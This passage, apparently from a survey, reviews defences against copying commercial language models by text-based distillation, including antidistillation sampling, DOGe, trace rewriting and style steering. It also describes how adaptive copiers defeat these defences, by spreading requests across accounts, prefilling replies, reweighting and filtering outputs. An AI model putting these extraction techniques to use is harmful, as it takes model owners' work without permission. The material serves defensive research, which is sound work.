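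*DistilLock* tries to hide the model's internals with hardware. The model runs on the customer's device within a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. Large models run slowly in such environments, so the system does much of the work on ordinary accelerators with obfuscated weights. The customer can distil from the outputs of this black-box teacher without seeing its internals. This protects the hidden layers, but the model no longer has open weights in the usual sense, and the owner still has to decide what the outputs should reveal.

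A copier who has the weights can also feed the model inputs that a normal service would never accept. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) found that students learned more when both teacher and student received perturbed inputs during pre-training. Perturbing only the teacher's inputs gave about 90% of the improvement, and perturbing only the student's gave about a third, so most of the benefit came from seeing how the teacher responds to inputs outside ordinary text. These teachers had no defence, but a matrix or a retrained teacher that misleads students on normal questions might not mislead them on perturbed ones, since its training never covered them.

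## Students trained only on a language model's text

Most customers of a commercial language model receive only its text, so people who want to copy the model usually have to use text-based distillation. They send it thousands of prompts, keep the replies, and fine-tune a student to reproduce the model's reply to each prompt.

### The usual case for commercial models

According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), token probabilities were once widely available, but many providers restricted them because they helped outsiders extract parts of a model. Text alone was still enough to make useful copies. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) gives two examples from 2023. Stanford's Alpaca project fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 replies from GPT-3.5, and the Vicuna project used 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a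 site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT.

The recent cases are accusations by the companies whose models served as teachers. Anthropic's February 2026 post on distillation attacks describes carefully designed prompts, some aimed at particular abilities and others covering a broad range of tasks. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI, in a memorandum to a US House select committee the same month, alleged that DeepSeek had automated its access and sent requests through third-party services to avoid detection. IBTimes UK has since reported accusations that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI copied capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

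Providers also hold back part of the text. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, and this trace is valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the traces from its o-series models, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed two further measures: inserting invented tool definitions into some prompts, and summarising the reasoning between uses of tools.

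### What the written words teach

If the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y_1, y_2, … y_n, the student's loss is

−Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the student's probability for each token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. Every token is a one-hot target, so smoothing the teacher could affect the student only through the choice of words, which sensible decoding leaves almost unchanged.

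Text can also show the steps that lead to an answer. Suppose a hall has 12 rows of 8 seats, a quarter of the seats must stay empty, and the question is how many that is. The answer "24" alone gives little information about how to find it. A reply that gives "12 × 8 = 96" and then "a quarter of 96 is 24" breaks the problem into two steps, each easy to predict from the text before it.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much these steps help a student. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 1.0%, 11.3% and 12% to 16%.

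The reasoning therefore helped far more on the easier problems than on the harder ones, where it added at most five points. Part of the difference on GSM8K is probably because a student trained on bare answers learns to reply without any working, which is a handicap in arithmetic. Students trained on summaries of the reasoning learned less than those trained on the full traces, but still learned a useful amount.

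### Choosing words that teach badly

A defence against this student has to change the words themselves. In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues proposed doing so while the teacher writes, with a method called antidistillation sampling. Like the matrix of Fang and colleagues, it relies on a surrogate student, here called the proxy. For each possible next token w, it changes the teacher's probability p(w) to

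p'(w) ∝ p(w) exp(λ g·∇ln s(w))

Here s(w) is the proxy's probability for w, g is the direction of weight change that most increases the proxy's loss on the task, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Training the proxy to write w moves its weights along the gradient ∇ln s(w). If this direction aligns with g, learning w makes the proxy worse at the task, so the method makes w more likely.

The method compares the proxy's outputs at slightly different weights, because calculating a gradient for each of tens of thousands of tokens would take far too long. It favours tokens that become more likely when the weights shift along g.

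Allouah and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On GSM8K, it lowered the student's accuracy from 57% to 34%. The teacher's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 82.1%, and its replies took 2.9 times as long to generate. On MATH, the student's accuracy fell from 15% to 9% and the teacher's fell by only 0.6 points, but replies took almost four times as long to generate. Some replies were also useless, including one in which the teacher restated the question and then repeated "raid" over and over.

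Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe* (short for Defensive Output Generation), avoid the delay by building the change into the model. They retrain only its last layer, which produces the logits, to reduce

L_SFT − λ · average KL(p, s_i)

The first term is the ordinary loss on correct replies, and the second rewards the teacher for differing from several proxy students s_i. The second term has a plus sign in the paper's formula, but the accompanying text describes maximising the divergence. This term applies only to the reasoning, so that the final answer stays correct. Like label smoothing, the defence acts on the output probabilities, but it can change which token is most probable, and therefore the text.

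Li and colleagues report that the teacher keeps or improves its performance. But when Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) ran both defences on general-knowledge tests in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, each lowered the teacher's accuracy. They also had a Gemini model rate 150 replies to MATH problems for coherence, naturalness and readability. The ordinary teacher's replies averaged 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for antidistillation sampling and 2.4 for DOGe, whose replies contained long runs of repeated phrases. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and they ran the sampling at a higher λ than Allouah and colleagues did, so gentler settings might have produced better replies.

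### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

Ma and colleagues' own defence keeps the teacher unchanged and uses a second model to rewrite each reply before the customer sees it. They chose the second model's instruction with an automated search, in which a language model proposed candidates and each was scored by how much it lowered the accuracy of three proxy students. The highest-scoring instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". The table shows students' accuracy in per cent.

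| Test | Student | Original reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriting model, which had about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher's own model did the rewriting, the teacher scored 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2%, a smaller but still large effect on the student.

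Students trained on the rewritten traces score close to those trained on final answers, and Allouah and colleagues found a likely reason. In the rewritten GSM8K data that Ma and colleagues published, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the traces had five words or fewer. On this evidence, the defence works mainly by deleting the reasoning. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to solve the problems in the same obscure style from the start, students did about as well as with ordinary replies, so the vocabulary can't explain much of the drop in scores.

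Deletion would also explain why two countermeasures failed. Paraphrasing the replies and giving more weight to their most informative steps both made the students worse, and neither could restore missing steps. Deletion also prevents honest customers from checking the working. The Gemini model rated the rewritten replies 3.8 out of 5, but that rating covers answers to MATH problems, not the two-word traces, which come from GSM8K.

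Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, keep the reasoning but corrupt its style. They use a detector to identify suspected copiers and change the replies only for them. There are four styles: informal thinking aloud, an irrelevant digression, a false start that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. To make the model adopt a style, they collect 200 pairs of plain and styled replies and average the difference in its internal activations. This gives a steering vector v for a layer of the network, and during writing they add it to that layer's activations x:

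x' = x + a‖x‖ v/‖v‖

The number a sets the strength of the change, and multiplying by ‖x‖ keeps the change proportional to the size of the activations. The system picks a style at random for each request, so a copier can't learn to recognise just one.

With Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, the mixture of styles lowered the GSM8K accuracy of three students by roughly 9% to 11%. A stronger student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%. But a copier could have another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rewrite the replies in plain language, and students then learned from them easily. Replies with digressions, false starts or jargon became more useful than before, apparently because the longer replies contained more detail.

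The detector is another weak point. The students' losses were large only when at least 75% of their training replies had a corrupted style, and there was little effect at 50% or below. A copier who spreads requests over many accounts would therefore need only half of the requests to go undetected. Honest customers get normal replies unless the detector flags them by mistake, a problem that Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave for later work.

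### Nine simple defences compared

Jiang tested simpler changes under identical conditions. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended). The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the replies after one of nine defences had altered them. Three defences paraphrased the replies with increasing freedom, three replaced some of them with plausible wrong ones, two cut them off at a maximum length, and one removed the reasoning.

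The next table shows the student's accuracy on MATH-500 and HumanEval+ (programming), and its MT-Bench score out of 10 for conversation. The last column shows the average fall in the teacher's scores on the three tests, as a share of its scores without the defence.

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Loss to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
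| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong replies | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong replies | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

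Only one of the 27 results shows substantial protection. Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's accuracy in mathematics but didn't harm its programming, perhaps because a program contains its own solution. Wrong replies steadily lowered the conversation score but had little effect on the other two tests. Jiang concludes that such defences are generally insufficient, even against a copier who asks each question once and trains on the reply. Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off, because it gave no protection and broke some of the teacher's programs, lowering the teacher's HumanEval+ score by 9% to 12%.

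The smaller differences are mostly noise. With 500 mathematics problems and 164 programming problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

The one success is also hard to interpret. Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the reasoning from a finished reply shouldn't change whether its final answer is right. The deletion step may have damaged many of the answers, or the scoring program may have failed to find them. If the deletion step damaged them, the student's training text had bad answers as well as missing reasoning.

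None of the ten runs tests the student before distillation, so the table doesn't show how much it gained from the undefended teacher. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already a capable model, which might explain how it could train on data with 30% wrong replies and lose only about a point in mathematics.

### How far a copier may adapt

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies what the copier can do. They propose specifying three things: the number of requests the copier can make (Q), the number of different prompts available (D), and the interface, meaning what the copier can send, what the provider does to the reply and what comes back. They don't count work the copier does on its own computers.

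They applied this to antidistillation sampling, with the original models and 5,231 questions from GSM8K. They used five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still got at least 70% right, and gave the copier more freedom in stages:

- With one request per question, the copier deleted repetitive passages from the replies before training. Without this step, the stronger settings had left students worse than an untrained model. With it, students beat the untrained model at all five strengths.
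- With more requests than questions, the copier repeated questions that the teacher had got wrong. Twice as many requests as questions almost cancelled the defence at its three weakest settings.
- Some interfaces let a customer write the beginning of the reply. Starting every reply with the single word "First" added about 5 points, and with enough requests the students almost matched those of an undefended teacher at every strength.

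From Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, Anthropic no longer lets users write the start of the model's reply, but DeepSeek still does. The same defence could therefore work on one company's service and fail on another's.

Libon and colleagues suggest setting Q, the number of requests the copier can make per question, to the average number an honest customer would need to get a correct answer, because honest customers also have to ask again when a defence spoils a reply. If each attempt succeeded independently 70% of the time, Q would be about 1.4. The copier therefore gets more requests against a stronger defence.

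Allouah and colleagues let the copier adapt much less. Their copier gives some replies more weight in training, without making extra requests or altering any replies. The weight of a reply with value v is proportional to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the student is. The value measures whether training on the reply would reduce the student's loss on a separate set of problems. Antidistillation sampling tries to keep this same quantity low, and the copier calculates it for the replies the defence let through.

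This undid most of the protection. On GSM8K, the score of the defended teacher's student rose from 34% to 52%, compared with 57% for students of the undefended teacher. On MATH, it rose from 9% to 13%, compared with 15%.

A simple filter helped the student much less. When Allouah and colleagues discarded every reply that repeated a token more than eight times in a row or contained characters from an unexpected script, the student gained only 2.6 points. Libon and colleagues had success with deleting repetitions, possibly because their method kept the rest of each reply, which may have contained useful steps.

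Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

p'(w) ∝ p(w)^(1−γ) s(w)^γ

This favours words that are plausible under both models. With a uniform proxy, the formula would raise the temperature of the teacher's outputs to 1/(1−γ) rather than smooth them. With γ = 0.65 on GSM8K, the adaptive student reached 49%, slightly less than with antidistillation sampling. The teacher scored 81.6% and took 1.6 times as long to write its replies. A Claude model also rated more of the teacher's reasoning as easy to check. But this defence too lost much of its effect against the adaptive student, which scored ten points more than a student that gave every reply equal weight.

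### Which student the copier has to beat

A smoothing-trained student for text would learn with label smoothing from the same prompts, paired with correct replies that did not come from the teacher. The two papers on evaluation use other baselines. Libon and colleagues compare each student with the untrained model and with students of an undefended teacher. Allouah and colleagues, like Jiang, mainly compare each student with students of an undefended teacher. As with smoothed teachers, comparison with an undefended teacher's students doesn't show whether the defended model is still worth copying.

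The closest substitute for the smoothing-trained student is the one that Allouah and colleagues trained on questions and final answers alone. On GSM8K it scored only 3.4%, so antidistillation sampling leaves the teacher well worth copying, even for a student that gives all the replies equal weight. On MATH it scored 11.3%, which is more than the equal-weight student's 9.0% but less than the adaptive student's 13.5%, so the teacher looks undistillable unless the student adapts. The adaptive student's lead is weak evidence, because it is only about twice the standard error of that student's score.

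Trace rewriting fails the same test in five of the six rows of the earlier table, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B on MATH. The defence took away most of what students learned from the original reasoning, but that does not count under the strict test.

Training on bare answers is too easy a baseline to beat, however, because it teaches the student to answer without reasoning. Jiang reports that the student trained without reasoning did worse in mathematics than before distillation. The adaptive copiers in these experiments also had more than bare answers. Repeating the questions that the teacher got wrong requires knowing the right answers, and weighting the replies by value requires a separate set of problems with trusted solutions. GSM8K and MATH both come with worked solutions written by people. Training a student directly on those, with and without label smoothing,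 would show whether the copier needed the teacher.

Copiers of commercial models often lack worked solutions. Libon and colleagues propose setting a copier's budget by comparison with the next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. The baseline could be chosen the same way. A copier without worked solutions could still get replies from a freely available open model, so a defended teacher is worth copying only if its text produces a better student than the open model's text.
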